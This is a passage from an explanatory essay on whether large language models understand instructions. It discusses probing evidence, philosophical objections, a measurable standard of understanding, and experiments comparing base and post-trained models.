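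Finding only a trace of an instruction is weaker evidence. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that adding a sentence telling the model to think step by step recognisably changed its internal representation of the same question. But any added sentence might do so, and a model can represent an instruction without obeying it. A more useful experiment would examine failures, such as responses that exceed a word limit. If the activations still represented the limit correctly, the model probably registered it but couldn't keep to it.

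### What would count as understanding?

Some philosophers use a standard for understanding that no test score could meet. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" from knowing anything about stars, and argues that a simple question-answering model doesn't know that a person is asking. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models have no intention to communicate, partly because they are trained only to predict tokens. That premise doesn't fit RLHF or RLVR, which reward whole responses, but rewarding good responses doesn't necessarily teach a model that someone is there to read them.

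Experiments can answer this question only if "understanding" is defined as something measurable. A reasonable standard is that, even for requests unlike those in its training, a model's response changes when the meaning changes and stays suitable when only the wording changes. Researchers would also need to separate understanding from skill. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) does this by checking whether an answer is of the kind the instruction asked for, even if it is wrong. For example, a model that names the wrong city when asked for a capital has still understood what kind of answer to give.

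Most of the models tested in 2021 failed this standard, and the leading models of 2025 met much of it. InstructGPT's transfer to code and GPT-3's improvement on new AmbiBench tasks after a little training are modest evidence of the same kind.

To test whether the understanding came from pretraining or post-training, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same unfamiliar constraints, using the best prompt they can find for the base model, and score both with a program at several model sizes. If the base model did as well as the post-trained one, post-training would only have brought out what the base model could already do. The base model would have to come from a developer that kept instruction data out of pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues note that this is becoming less common.
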